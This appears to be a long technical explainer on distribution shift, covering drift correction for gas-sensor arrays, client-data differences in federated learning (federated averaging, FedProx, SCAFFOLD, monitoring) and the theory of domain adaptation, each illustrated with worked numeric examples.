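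The adaptive schedule lowered the mean squared error across all sensors by 11.4% on average compared with fixed intervals. The typical error of the worst sensor fell by up to 44%, while the stable sensors became very slightly less accurate. When calibrations were as frequent as one every ten hours, the adaptive schedule was at least 10% worse than the fixed one.

### Correcting the signal

**Baseline correction** needs only a clean-air reading shortly before each measurement. An engineer can subtract that reading from the measurement or divide the measurement by it. Subtraction corrects a shift in the baseline alone, while division corrects drift that scales the gain and baseline by the same factor. Suppose a sensor has a gain of 1 and a baseline of 2, so that 10 ppm reads 12. Subtraction gives 10 and division gives 6. If the gain and baseline both halve, 10 ppm reads 6 against a baseline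 of 1, so division still gives 6 but subtraction gives 5. If only the baseline changes, rising to 4, 10 ppm reads 14, so subtraction still gives 10 but division gives 3.5. Neither method corrects a change in gain alone.

The 36-month data already include both corrections, since two of the eight features per sensor are the change in resistance from baseline and a normalised version of that change. The fall to 49% happened despite them.

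A related approach subtracts an earlier reading from the current one, which suppresses slow drift and leaves the fast response to the gas. *LDAC-Net* (2026) notes that this usually uses a single hand-picked time lag for all sensors and substances, and that it discards the absolute level, which also helps identify the gas. The paper's network learns several lags from the data.

**Recalibration**, the two-reading calculation shown above, corrects gain and baseline together. For an electronic nose, it requires measuring samples of several known gases in every period and fitting a regression that maps new readings onto old ones. Yan and colleagues call this demanding, especially for users without training.

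**Component removal** looks for the direction in which readings drift and removes it from the data. Suppose a reference gas reads 10 and 10 on two sensors when they are new, and 8 and 9 a year later. The drift has moved the first reading by 2 for every 1 on the second, so "first reading minus twice the second" is −10 both times. A classifier that uses only this number is unaffected by the drift, but it loses information. A gas that reads 12 and 11 also gives −10, so the classifier can no longer distinguish it from the reference.

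The method also assumes that the readings for all gases drift in the same direction and keep doing so. In Zhang and Zhang's comparison, a version based on principal component analysis averaged 45.7% accuracy over batches 2 to 10 when trained on batch 1, compared with 38.9% for the plain support vector machine. Orthogonal signal correction, a variant that needs no repeated reference gas, removes variation unrelated to the gas labels in the training data, so it can remove only the kinds of drift that those data contain.

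### Correcting the classifier

Other methods leave the readings alone and change the model. They differ mainly in how many new labelled measurements they need, meaning measurements of a gas that someone has identified independently.

A **classifier ensemble** trains a separate classifier on each period and combines their votes. Vergara and colleagues introduced it with the 36-month data, and it needs a labelled batch from every period. Zhang and Zhang report that its accuracy averages 80.0% when every batch before the one tested is labelled, and is 65% on batch 10. Training only on the latest batch is less reliable. A support vector machine trained on batch 9 scored 22.6% on batch 10, while one trained on batch 1 scored 34.5%. Batch 9 has only 470 measurements, all from before the final gap.

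**Adaptation to unlabelled data** needs labels only from the first period, plus unlabelled readings from the new one. The usual approach is to transform the old and new readings so that their distributions are similar, then train the classifier on the transformed old readings. Yan and colleagues compared fourteen such methods and variants, including their own maximum independence domain adaptation. The best raised average accuracy from 66.3% to 73.2%. On batch 10, all fourteen scored between 44.8% and 54.6%, compared with 48.8% without adaptation. Matching distributions has the same weakness as rescaling within a batch. If the mixture of gases has changed, making the batches look alike shifts readings of one gas onto those of another. Batch 10 has an equal number of readings for each gas, unlike any earlier batch.

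Later methods use larger models for the same purpose. *Unsupervised Attention-Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation Framework for Drift Compensation* (2024) uses two labelled early data sets instead of one. *Real-Time Correction and Long-Term Drift Compensation in MOS Gas Sensor Arrays* (2025) adapts a neural network incrementally as new batches arrive.

**A few new labels** help much more than a better transformation. Zhang and Zhang used an extreme learning machine, a network with one hidden layer whose input weights are random and fixed, so that training only has to find the output weights β. Their method chooses β to minimise

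½‖β‖² + ½ C_S · (squared error on old data) + ½ C_T · (squared error on new labelled data)

They set C_S to 0.01 and C_T to 10, so each new label counts as much as a thousand old ones. With 20 new labels per batch, the new data have a total weight of 200, compared with 4.45 for the 445 measurements of batch 1. Average accuracy was 80.8% with 20 labels per batch and 87.0% with 30. A second version, which also uses the unlabelled readings, reached 91.9% with 50. Fifty labels is not a small number for every batch, since it is almost a third of batch 4. Even with 50 labels, accuracy on batch 10 was only 59.5%.

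**Online updating** changes the model after every sample without storing any, which suits devices with little memory. Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, built such a system from spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses as nerve cells do. For each new sample, the network treats its own strongest output as the correct answer and strengthens the connections that produced it. In simulations with 36 sensor channels and five gases, they trained the system on the first ten of 50 stages and let it update itself without labels on the other 40. It was more accurate under gradual drift, random drift, sensor failure and abrupt change than versions that lacked either the adapting first network or online learning.

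Dong and colleagues also tested the system on the 36-month data, where it beat an ensemble and two other methods. But for each method, they report only the score on the gas where it did best. A classifier could score 95% on its best gas and average only 50% over six gases, so their figures cannot be compared with the averages over all gases in other papers.

A model that learns from its own answers can also reinforce its mistakes. One safeguard is to learn only from samples on which several models agree. Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026), in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*, required three classifiers to agree with high confidence when identifying diseases of acorns by smell. Of 7,960 labels accepted this way, one was wrong. But when they started with labels for only about 3% of the data, no samples met a 90% confidence threshold, so the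 model learned nothing new. The experiment did not test sensor ageing.

### The same data under different tests

Published scores on the 36-month data range from below 50% to 99%, and much of that range comes from how researchers divide the batches.

| Labelled training data | Test data | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 90% of all measurements | The other 10%, in rotation | Random forest | F1 of 0.98 (Schaller and colleagues) |
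| Batches 1 to 5 | Batches 6 to 10 | Random forest | F1 of 0.56 (Schaller and colleagues) |
| Batches 1 to 5 | Batches 6 to 10 | Automatically built ensemble | F1 of 0.76 (Schaller and colleagues) |
| Nine batches | The remaining batch, in rotation | Several classifiers | Accuracy of 0.85 to 0.89 (Siwek and colleagues) |
| Batch 1 | Each later batch | Logistic regression | Average accuracy of 66.3% (Yan and colleagues) |
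| Batch 1 and 50 labels per later batch | Each later batch | Weighted extreme learning machine | Average accuracy of 91.9% (Zhang and Zhang) |

The F1 score combines precision (the share of a model's identifications of a gas that are correct) with recall (the share of that gas's samples that the model finds). F1 and accuracy are not interchangeable, but the difference between them is too small to explain the gaps between the rows.

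Schaller and colleagues argue that randomly splitting the data overstates performance, because the training set then includes measurements from the same weeks as the test set, and the model is never tested on an unfamiliar month. When they trained on the 3,633 measurements in batches 1 to 5 and tested on the 10,277 in batches 6 to 10, no existing model exceeded an F1 of 0.60. Their own system, which automatically searches over model types and settings and combines the best, reached 0.76. Vergara's ensemble fell from 0.98 to 0.29, which fits the fact that the method requires fresh labels.

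Siwek and colleagues kept whole batches together, so the training data never included measurements from the same batch as a test measurement. But when they tested on batch 3, for example, the model had already learned from batches 4 to 10, which a device in use could not have done. Hurst and colleagues' curves had the same advantage because they could also use later calibrations. Siwek and colleagues also withheld one gas from each training run to test whether the system could recognise an unknown smell, so their classifiers distinguished five gases instead of six.

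Training on early batches and testing on later ones is the closest match for a company deciding how long a device will work unattended. The result for 50 labels per batch instead shows how well the device works if someone brings known gases to it in every period. Other recent studies cover shorter spans. *Temperature-Modulated MEMS Gas Sensor Array Enabled by Physics-Informed Deep Learning*, from 2026, trains on a fresh array and tests on the same array after 30 days of ageing, with a small set of calibration samples. A good score after 30 days is weak evidence of how the device will perform in its third year.

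### Replacing the sensor

When a sensor's gain falls far enough, noise swamps its response and no calculation can restore the lost information. In the breath study, Yan and colleagues replaced the badly aged sensors in both devices at about day 200. Replacement needs physical access and a spare part, and it turns the slow decline in a(t) into a jump. The reference history has to start again, and the old sensor's calibrations don't predict how the new one will behave. A classifier trained on the old sensor's readings may also fail on the new sensor's, even though the new sensor works perfectly. The two devices were the same model, but their responses still differed after day 200.

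## How do data gathered in different places differ, and how does federated learning cope?

Two electronic noses of the same model can respond differently on the same day, and data from different hospitals, factories or phones differ much more. Privacy, law or slow connections often stop the owners from pooling their raw data. Federated learning trains one model across these data holders, called clients, without moving those data. Its standard method, federated averaging, works well when the clients' data are similar, but when they differ, the shared model can converge to the wrong solution, even if no client's data change over time.

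### Federated averaging step by step

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. Training runs in rounds:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data, making E passes in batches of B examples.
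3. Each client sends its new weights back and keeps its data.
4. The server averages the weights, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples. The average is the model for the next round.

With E = 5 local epochs and a batch size of B = 10, a client with 600 examples takes 5 × 600 / 10 = 300 training steps per round, and a client with 6,000 examples takes 3,000.

If every client takes a single step on all its data at once, the weighted average of their models is exactly the model that one step on the pooled data would give. Differences between clients then do no harm, but they have to exchange the whole model after every step. McMahan and colleagues assume that a phone uploads at 1 megabyte per second or less and takes part in only a few rounds a day, so they have each client do more computation between exchanges. In their experiments, this cut the number of rounds by a factor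 of 10 to 100.

In one experiment, two digit-recognition networks were trained on separate samples of 600 images, and their weights were then averaged. The average was a bad model when the networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same ones, it had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on this effect by starting all clients in a round from the same model.

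### Five kinds of difference

Avent and colleagues list five ways clients' data can differ, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Federated Transfer Learning* (Guo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same five. These kinds of difference put different limits on what one shared model can do.

| What differs | Example | Can one shared model suit every client? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, P(X) | Some cars drive on the left and others on the right | In principle yes, because each input has the same right answer everywhere |
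| Label frequencies, P(Y) | Cactuses grow in one camera's garden and never in another's | Partly, because the predicted probabilities need adjusting to local frequencies |
| Appearance of a class, P(X\|Y) | Snow covers parked cars in only some parts of a country | Yes, unless one client's version of a class looks like another client's version of a different class |
| Labelling rule, P(Y\|X) | At a yellow light, some drivers should stop and others continue | No, unless the input reveals which client it came from |
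| Quantity | One hospital has a hundred times as many records | Yes, because only the weights in the average change |

The driving examples come from Criado and colleagues. The garden cameras come from *Modular Federated Learning* (Vicente et al., 2025), which describes a hypothetical pair of identical cameras at houses in different countries. The example is useful because only the surroundings differ.

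Some of these differences are easier to measure than others. A site can count its labels and report the totals without revealing any single record. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) considers differences in quantity manageable as long as the server knows how many samples each client has, but finds differences in inputs hard to quantify, partly because they are vaguely defined. In federated averaging, a client with ten times the data also takes ten times as many steps per round, so its copy of the model moves further from the others.

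Real datasets probably mix all five kinds of difference. But Avent and colleagues note that most experiments with artificial clients have divided an ordinary dataset by label. The results of such experiments are most informative about differences in label frequency.

### Why fixed differences still harm training

In the earlier example of client drift, both clients trained until they reached their own optima. The error is smaller with less local training. Suppose a model again has a single weight w, and two clients hold equal amounts of data. Client A's loss is 0.5w², which is smallest at w = 0. Client B's loss is 2(w − 1)², which is smallest at w = 1. The slopes of the two losses, w and 4(w − 1), add up to zero at w = 0.8, so this is the best shared weight.

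In each training step, a client moves its weight against the slope, multiplied by a learning rate of 0.1. Client A's weight therefore shrinks by 10% per step, and client B's distance from 1 shrinks by 40%. After K local steps the server averages the two weights. Over many rounds the average settles where a further round no longer changes it:

w = (1 − 0.6^K) / (2 − 0.9^K − 0.6^K)

With one local step this is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80, the correct answer. With ten steps it is 0.994 / 1.645, or about 0.60, and with very many it approaches 0.5. At 0.60 the average loss is 24% above its minimum, and at 0.5 it is 56% above.

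Client B's loss is four times as steep as client A's, so in one step B covers 40% of the distance to its own optimum while A covers 10%. This 4:1 ratio places the average at 0.8. After ten steps the figures are 99% and 65%. After very many steps both clients have reached their optima, the ratio is 1:1, and the server no longer receives any information about how sharply each client's loss rises away from its optimum.

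Charles and Konečný (2020) prove the general version for quadratic losses in *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods*. Training with several local steps is equivalent to ordinary training on a different loss, which they call a surrogate. The surrogate has its minimum in a different place but is easier to minimise. In the example, starting from w = 0, three rounds of ten local steps bring the weight to 0.60, while three rounds of one step bring it only to 0.46. From round five, the single-step version is closer to the true minimum. A system that can run only three rounds is therefore better off with ten local steps, despite the bias.

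This helps explain why papers can disagree about how serious the problem is. *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (2026) says that the effect of differing data on federated averaging is not fully settled, and that such differences do not always prevent convergence. The two-client model always converges, but whether it converges near 0.8 depends on the number of local steps and the learning rate.

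### Mammal photographs from five continents

Hsieh, Phanishayee and colleagues (2020) ran one of the first large tests on natural differences between data from different places, described in *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning*. They searched the photo site Flickr for mammals, removed wrong results with an image classifier, and kept 736,005 pictures of 41 classes. They used each picture's location tag to assign it to a continent.

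Label frequencies differed greatly between continents. If every continent had supplied the same number of photographs, Oceania would have had 92% of the kangaroo pictures and Africa 72% of the zebra pictures. In the raw data, Oceania had only 6% of all pictures but more than 70% of the kangaroo pictures.

One study treated each continent as one client and trained the image classifier GoogLeNet. The baseline was a model trained on randomly shuffled pictures, with all clients synchronising after every step. Compared with this baseline, federated averaging with 20 local steps lost 3.2 percentage points of accuracy, and Gaia, which sends only weight changes above a threshold, lost 3.7. When the data were split into 13 subcontinents, the losses grew to 5.5 and 5.2 points. Both methods kept their accuracy when the pictures were randomly distributed, so the losses came from the geographical split.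 The losses were moderate partly because most classes appear on every continent, if only rarely.

A harsher, artificial split reduced accuracy more. Hsieh and colleagues divided CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images of ten kinds of object, among five clients, giving each two of the ten classes. They tested federated averaging, Gaia and gradient compression, which sends only the largest gradients (the slopes used in training). Across four network types, these methods lost between 3 and 74 points of accuracy. The 74-point loss is a misleading measure of the effect of skewed labels, because it came from a network called ResNet20 trained with gradient compression, which scored 10%, the same as random guessing, on both skewed and shuffled data.

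The results for federated averaging show the effect of local steps, in percent accuracy:

| Clients synchronise | AlexNet, shuffled | AlexNet, split by class | ResNet20, shuffled | ResNet20, split by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 74.9 | 75.0 | 83.7 | 44.3 |
| Every 5 steps | 73.7 | 62.8 | 73.6 | 31.3 |
| Every 20 steps | 73.4 | 59.4 | 73.8 | 28.1 |
| Every 200 steps | 73.7 | 53.2 | 75.7 | 27.3 |
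| Every 1,000 steps | 73.4 | 23.9 | 74.3 | 22.8 |

AlexNet behaves like the two-client example. Frequent synchronisation removes the loss, and long local training on split data ruins the model. The number of local steps hardly matters on shuffled data.

In face recognition, differences between clients' data also hurt accuracy on people who were not in the training set. Hsieh and colleagues divided the people in the training photographs between two clients, then tested the model on whether two pictures of new faces showed the same person. Models trained with Gaia and with federated averaging were both 50% accurate, no better than chance.

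### The batch normalisation problem

ResNet20 lost 39 points even when its clients synchronised after every step, so client drift cannot be the cause. The network uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside it to mean zero and unit variance. During training it calculates the mean and variance from the current batch of examples, but during testing it uses estimates for all the data. A client that holds only images of cats and trucks therefore calculates statistics that do not fit a test set with all ten classes.

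Hsieh and colleagues found that, in a smaller network with two clients, batch means differed between clients by 6% to 61% on split data and 1% to 5% on shuffled data. Rescaling each batch of electronic-nose readings fails for much the same reason when the mixture of gases changes.

Group normalisation calculates its statistics from each example separately, so it does not depend on which classes a client holds. The smaller network using it reached 79.2% accuracy on split data with full synchronisation, as good as on shuffled data. Federated averaging still lost 8.9 points, 19.8 fewer than it lost with batch normalisation. Replacing batch normalisation therefore fixes a fault that more communication cannot fix, but other methods are needed to deal with client drift.

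Hsieh and colleagues tuned the learning rates for shuffled data and full synchronisation, then used the same values everywhere. Charles and Konečný later found that when communication is limited, tuning the learning rates is often enough to come close to the best result. Part of the loss in the table may therefore come from learning rates that suited the baseline better than the method under test. The networks are also old and small by current standards.

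### Correcting the training

The simplest correction is to synchronise more often, which works against client drift whatever kind of difference causes it, provided the connection can carry the traffic. SkewScout, a system built by Hsieh and colleagues, estimates how far the clients' models have diverged and automatically adjusts the amount of communication to match. Used with Gaia on CIFAR-10, it kept the accuracy of full synchronisation while sending 9.6 times less data under strong label skew and 34.1 times less under mild skew.

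Tuning the learning rates adds no traffic. If the clients in the two-client example use a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, they move less far apart in ten local steps, and the shared weight settles at 0.78 instead of 0.60. Progress is slow, but the server can compensate by multiplying the average change by four in each round.

A related method, FedProx, reduces the bias without eliminating it, by adding a penalty to each client's loss for moving away from the server's model. If the penalty is half the squared distance from that model and each client trains to completion, the shared weight settles at 0.62 instead of 0.5. A penalty ten times as strong brings it to 0.76, but each round then removes only 19% of the remaining distance to that value.

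Karimireddy and colleagues' method, SCAFFOLD, does eliminate it in this example. Each client keeps a record of its own usual update direction, and the server keeps the average of all clients' directions. In every local step, the client subtracts its own direction and adds the average. At w = 0.8 the slope is +0.8 for client A and −0.8 for client B. Once the records have settled, the correction cancels both slopes, and neither client moves away from 0.8 however many steps it takes.

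The table shows the shared weight under each method, starting from 0, when the best value is 0.80:

| Method | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One local step, learning rate 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Ten local steps, learning rate 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ten local steps, learning rate 0.01, server change × 4 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
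| Ten local steps, learning rate 0.1, SCAFFOLD | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Real training uses small random batches, which add noise. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case for smooth, bowl-shaped losses. SCAFFOLD removes the bias caused by differences between clients, but a small bias from the noise remains, and adding clients does not shrink it. The paper also proves that doubling the number of clients roughly halves the number of gradients each client must compute, up to a limit. In theory, cutting the error tenfold takes about ten times as many communication rounds with federated averaging, but only a fixed number of extra rounds with SCAFFOLD.

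SCAFFOLD needs clients that take part repeatedly, because each has to keep its record from one round to the next. This is possible for a group of hospitals but usually not for phones. Charles and Konečný describe a keyboard's next-word predictor that was trained for 3,000 rounds with up to 500 phones in each. That is at most 1.5 million phones, for an app with more than a billion installs, so hardly any phone takes part twice.

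Recent comparisons disagree on which method works best. *Fractional Order Federated Learning for Battery Electric Vehicle Energy Consumption Modeling* (2026) measured client drift on vehicle data and found the most with federated averaging, moderately less with FedProx, less again with SCAFFOLD and the least with its own method. *FedeRage* (2026) gave 30 clients at most two classes each and had only three take part per round. On CIFAR-10, its method beat SCAFFOLD while using less memory. Both papers tested their own proposals against older ones, so neither is a neutral ranking.

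### Who takes part in each round

A separate problem is that federated averaging picks only some of the clients in each round, so the shared model depends on which ones it picks. In the two-client example, suppose the shared weight is 0.60 and only one client takes part in the next round, with ten local steps. The weight moves to 0.21 if that client is A and to 1.00 if it is B.

*FedEve* (2025) calls this "period drift" and uses a simulation to distinguish it from client drift. To produce only period drift, the experiment starts with clients that have different data, then in each round mixes the selected clients' data and redistributes the mixture evenly among them. Clients in the same round then have similar data, but the mixture still differs from round to round. To produce only client drift, the experiment starts with clients that have similar data and in each round redistributes the selected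 clients' data unevenly. A real federated system could not run this test, which moves raw data between clients.

The selection is rarely random in practice. Avent and colleagues note that phones usually qualify for training at night, when they are charging and idle, so the time of day determines which longitudes supply the data. *Drift-Aware Federated Learning* (Fang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) finds that when some clients communicate much more often than others, the shared model favours the frequent ones. (Its "feature drift" is a change in the model's internal features, not in the data.) *FedeRage* had a larger advantage when some clients were available more often than others. In such cases a better correction for local training is not enough, because the server also has to adjust for how often each client appears.

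### When one model is not enough

All the corrections so far are meant to produce the best single model. If clients label the same input differently, even that model is wrong for some of them. For example, if some drivers should stop at a yellow light and others should continue, a shared model trained on data from both can only give a compromise.

Clustering divides the clients into groups and trains a model for each. It helps if the clients form a few groups with similar data and each group has enough data. *A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (2025) describes a common benchmark in which groups of clients hold the same images rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Success on this benchmark is weak evidence that clustering works in real use, because the experimenter created four distinct groups. The survey also reports that the boundaries between groups blur when differences in inputs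 dominate, and that methods sometimes group clients mainly by which labels they hold, which can lead each model to overfit its group's local data.

Personalisation gives each client its own model, or its own version of part of a model. Avent and colleagues point out that this can make a hard problem trivial. If every client holds only one class, a good shared model may be very difficult to train, but each client's own model can just always predict that class. Such a model will be wrong whenever the client meets a different class.

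Whether a client should use its own average or the overall average depends on how much data it has. Suppose the clients' true averages typically differ from the overall average by 1 unit, and the noise in a single reading has a standard deviation of 4. A client with 4 readings would estimate its own average with a typical error of 4 / √4 = 2, so the overall average, with a typical error of 1, is the better estimate. With 100 readings, the error of the client's own estimate falls to 0.4, making it the better one. The two are equally good at 16 readings.

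Partial personalisation is a compromise in which clients share some layers of a network and keep the others local. In the experiments of *FedAPM* (2025), three methods of this kind tended to converge better than federated averaging and FedProx, which share all layers. But personal layers sometimes increased client drift in the shared layers, because each client's shared layers adapted to its own personal ones. The paper's own method kept the local and shared models closest together and was the most accurate on most measures.

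Clients can also exchange predictions instead of weights. In *Prediction-space knowledge markets for communication-efficient federated learning on multimedia tasks* (2025), all clients label the same reference examples, and each learns most from clients whose predictions are accurate and similar to its own, so outliers have little influence. On CIFAR-10, individual clients' accuracy varied less from round to round than with federated averaging at the same communication budget. The method requires reference data that all clients may see and that resemble their own.

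### Monitoring without pooled data

An analyst can test whether a single sensor's old and new readings differ by comparing them directly. Federated clients cannot do this because no one may hold two clients' raw data, but they can compare how well the shared model performs at each site, how each site's training changes the model, and how well a model from one site performs at another.

SkewScout tests how much clients' data differ by sending a model from one client to another about every 500 batches and measuring its accuracy on a sample of the second client's training data. When Hsieh and colleagues trained GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10 with Gaia, accuracy fell after the move by an average of 0.4% if the data were shuffled and 39.6% if they were split by class. The test responds to any difference that affects predictions, so it can't identify the kind of difference. Comparing the weights directly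 would be a poor substitute. In another experiment, two clients' weights differed by only 0.5% on average, but their networks' activations for the same image differed by 173%.

Comparing clients' model updates requires no exchange beyond normal training. *Federated Learning of Car Aerodynamics Surrogates with Spectral Optimizers* (2026) divides the size of the average update by the average size of the clients' updates. This ratio is 100% if all the updates point in the same direction and lower if they partly cancel. In round five, the ratio for federated averaging was 87% with one local pass over the data and 80% with sixteen. For FedMuon, which uses a different optimiser, it was 60% and 36%.

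A low value of this share late in training does not show that anything is wrong. In the two-client example, a round of ten local steps from w = 0.8 moves client A by −0.52 and client B by +0.20, so averaging keeps about 45% of the movement. Once the weight has settled at 0.60, the movements cancel and the share is 0%. The share is also 0% for the correct method, which uses one local step, once its weight has settled at 0.80. Comparisons are therefore fair only at the same stage of training. The paper on electric vehicles reports the spread of drift across clients alongside its mean, because the mean can look normal even when a few clients are unstable.

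Clients normally differ in whatever quantity a system tracks. Suppose four sites have weekly losses of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.30 under the same model, each with a standard deviation of about 0.01 from week to week. With a single alarm limit of 0.25, the fourth site triggers an alarm every week although nothing has changed there, while a doubling of the first site's loss to 0.20 triggers none. Setting each site's limit three standard deviations above its own usual loss gives limits of 0.13 for the first site and 0.33 for the fourth, which detects the change at the first site and avoids the weekly false alarms at the fourth. The sites should calculate these losses with a frozen copy of the model, because every new round of training would otherwise shift all the baselines.

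Charles and Konečný note that a server generally cannot recognise a phone that returns, so it cannot keep a baseline for each one. The phone itself has to store its usual loss and compare new losses with it. The average over all participating phones is a poor replacement, since it changes through the night as phones in different time zones are plugged in. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. This protects privacy, because a single update to a simple text model can reveal which words a user typed, as McMahan and colleagues explain. But it also prevents the server from finding the client whose update is unusual, so that check too has to run on the clients.

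### Sites that took no part in training

A model that works at every participating hospital can still fail at one that did not take part in training. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), a survey and benchmark, therefore separates differences among participating clients from differences between participating and outside clients. Accuracy commonly drops on outside clients, and methods that correct client drift address only the differences among participants.

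The usual test set does not measure this drop. Hsieh and colleagues tested on a random 5% of the mammal photographs, which came from the same continents as the training data. To estimate accuracy at a new site, researchers have to train on all the sites but one, test on that one, and repeat this for each site. Leaving out Oceania, for example, would remove more than 70% of the kangaroo pictures from training and put them in the test set.

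Suppose a model is trained on four of five hospitals and tested on the fifth, with each hospital left out in turn, and the accuracies are 91%, 88%, 90%, 72% and 89%. The mean is 86%, but four hospitals are between 88% and 91% and the other is far below. A sixth hospital will probably see either about 90% or a result like the fourth hospital's, but five results are too few to estimate how likely the lower result is. If we knew what sets the fourth hospital apart, the sixth could check whether it shares that feature.

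Testing on held-out sites also assumes that future sites resemble the ones that volunteered. This assumption can fail systematically. Avent and colleagues give the example of a model that needs more memory to train than to run. Older phones then receive the model but never contribute data, so no test set drawn from the training phones can represent them. A site with no data yet can still only use the shared model, because it has nothing to personalise it with. Once it has collected some labelled examples, it can measure the model's accuracy directly. With 50 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but too large to detect a loss the size of the one the continental split caused.

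## What changes when a model is moved to new equipment or a new domain?

A hospital that receives a federated model it did not help train has a finished model but little labelled data of its own. A plant that has just replaced its gas detector is in the same position. Unlike sensor ageing, a move happens once, on a known date, so the owner can measure its effect before relying on the model.

### Domains and tasks

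*A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang, 2010) defines the standard terms. A domain is a set of possible inputs together with their distribution P(X), and a task is a set of possible answers together with P(Y|X). Transfer learning covers any case where the source and target differ in domain or task.

Read strictly, this definition makes many instrument changes count as changes of task. The replacement detector described earlier reads 9 at 10 ppm, so a reading of 9.5 should trigger an alarm on the new device but not on the old one. P(Y|X) has changed, although the alarm should still sound at 10 ppm. Engineers usually consider the task the same as long as the quantity to predict stays the same. The difference matters when they choose a method, because Pan and Yang's category for one task in two domains assumes an unchanged P(Y|X). A method built on that assumption would keep the old alarm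 rule, which is wrong for the new device.

When only the instrument changes, an engineer can measure the same samples on both devices and work out how to convert one device's readings into the other's. This is not possible when the population changes, because no sample belongs to both populations. The population changes, for example, when a spam filter is applied to a new user's email, or when a model that estimates dry matter in mangoes is applied to another variety.

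If P(Y|X) is the same in both populations, weighting the source data can correct for a difference in P(X). Suppose 80% of a source clinic's patients are under 60, compared with 20% at the target clinic, and a model errs on 5% of younger patients and 15% of older ones. Its error is 7% at the source clinic and 13% at the target clinic. Counting each younger source patient 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 times and each older one 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times gives 0.8 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 15% = 13%, which matches the target error without using any labels from the target clinic. The estimate is noisy, however, because the 20 older patients in a sample of 100 source patients carry 80% of the weight. This makes it about as uncertain as an estimate from 31 equally weighted patients.

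Weighting the training examples cannot correct for cases where the same input now corresponds to a different output. Pan and Yang report results for a system that locates a device indoors from the strength of Wi-Fi signals, which vary over time. When the model was used on data from a later period, its average error was 6.52 metres. Weighting reduced the error only to 5.51 metres, while a method that learned features common to both periods reduced it to 2.37 metres.

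When the task itself is new, engineers usually rely on pre-training and fine-tuning. In medical imaging, for example, the pre-training data can be ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu et al., 2026, *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*). Engineers then replace the last layer, which scores the old classes, and continue training on the new task. If they keep all the other layers fixed and the last layer has 512 inputs and two outputs, only 512 × 2 + 2 = 1,026 parameters remain to learn, even if the network has millions.

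### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an inequality that much later work on domain adaptation builds on. It applies to classifiers with two possible answers. Leaving out an allowance for sampling error, it reads:

target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ

The source error is the model's error on data from the source, which is easy to measure.

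The divergence d compares the source and target input distributions. Any two models in the class under consideration disagree on some share of the inputs, and this share can differ between source and target. Half of d is the largest such difference over all pairs of models. Because d depends only on inputs, unlabelled target data are enough to estimate it. Ben-David and colleagues do this by training a classifier to tell source samples from target samples. If the classifier mistakes 10% of the source samples for target samples and 20% of the target samples for source samples, half the divergence is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. If it does no better than guessing, the two error rates add up to 1 and the divergence is zero.

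The last term, λ, is the error of the best single model for both domains: its source error plus its target error.

The inequality follows from adding three bounds. The trained model's target error is at most the target error of the best joint model plus the share of target inputs on which the two models disagree. That share is at most their disagreement on the source plus ½ d. Their disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

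If the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 4%, the target error can't exceed 19%, though it may be much lower. In practice, the allowance for sampling error often makes the calculation useless. For a linear classifier with ten inputs, 10,000 unlabelled samples from each domain and 95% confidence, the theorem's allowance is about 60 percentage points. The inequality is more useful for showing what successful transfer depends on than for predicting an error rate.

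### Why λ matters

An alarm is due above a reading of 10 on the old gas detector and above 9 on the new one. If 3% of each device's readings are spread evenly between 9 and 10, a shared threshold of 9.5 gives 1.5% false alarms on the old device and 1.5% missed alarms on the new one. Every threshold between 9 and 10 has the same total error of 3%, and no threshold outside that range does better, so λ is 3%. If λ were 40%, no single threshold would work well on both devices, and a low error on the old one would not imply a low error on the new one.

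Unlabelled data from the new instrument cannot show whether the relationship between readings and labels has changed. A given gas lowers the resistance of some metal-oxide films and raises that of others. Suppose the new instrument's readings cluster at 2 and 8 in equal numbers, as the old one's did. On one make of sensor a reading of 8 indicates gas, and on another a reading of 2 does. The unlabelled readings are the same for both makes, so any method that uses only those readings produces the same model for both, and a model that is perfect for one is always wrong for the other. A single measurement of a known gas would show which make the new sensor is.

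Trying to make the domains look alike can create the problem. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and target inputs between 1 and 2. The right answer is "yes" for inputs between −0.5 and 1.5, so one rule is perfect for both domains and λ is zero. Moving the source inputs up by 1 and the target inputs down by 1 spreads both evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the divergence zero. But "yes" is now correct above 0.5 for source inputs and below 0.5 for target inputs. Any model is therefore wrong about each value in exactly one domain, and its source and target errors add up to 100%. If a model had a perfect source score, it would be wrong on every target input, but an engineer without target labels would see only the perfect score and the matched inputs.

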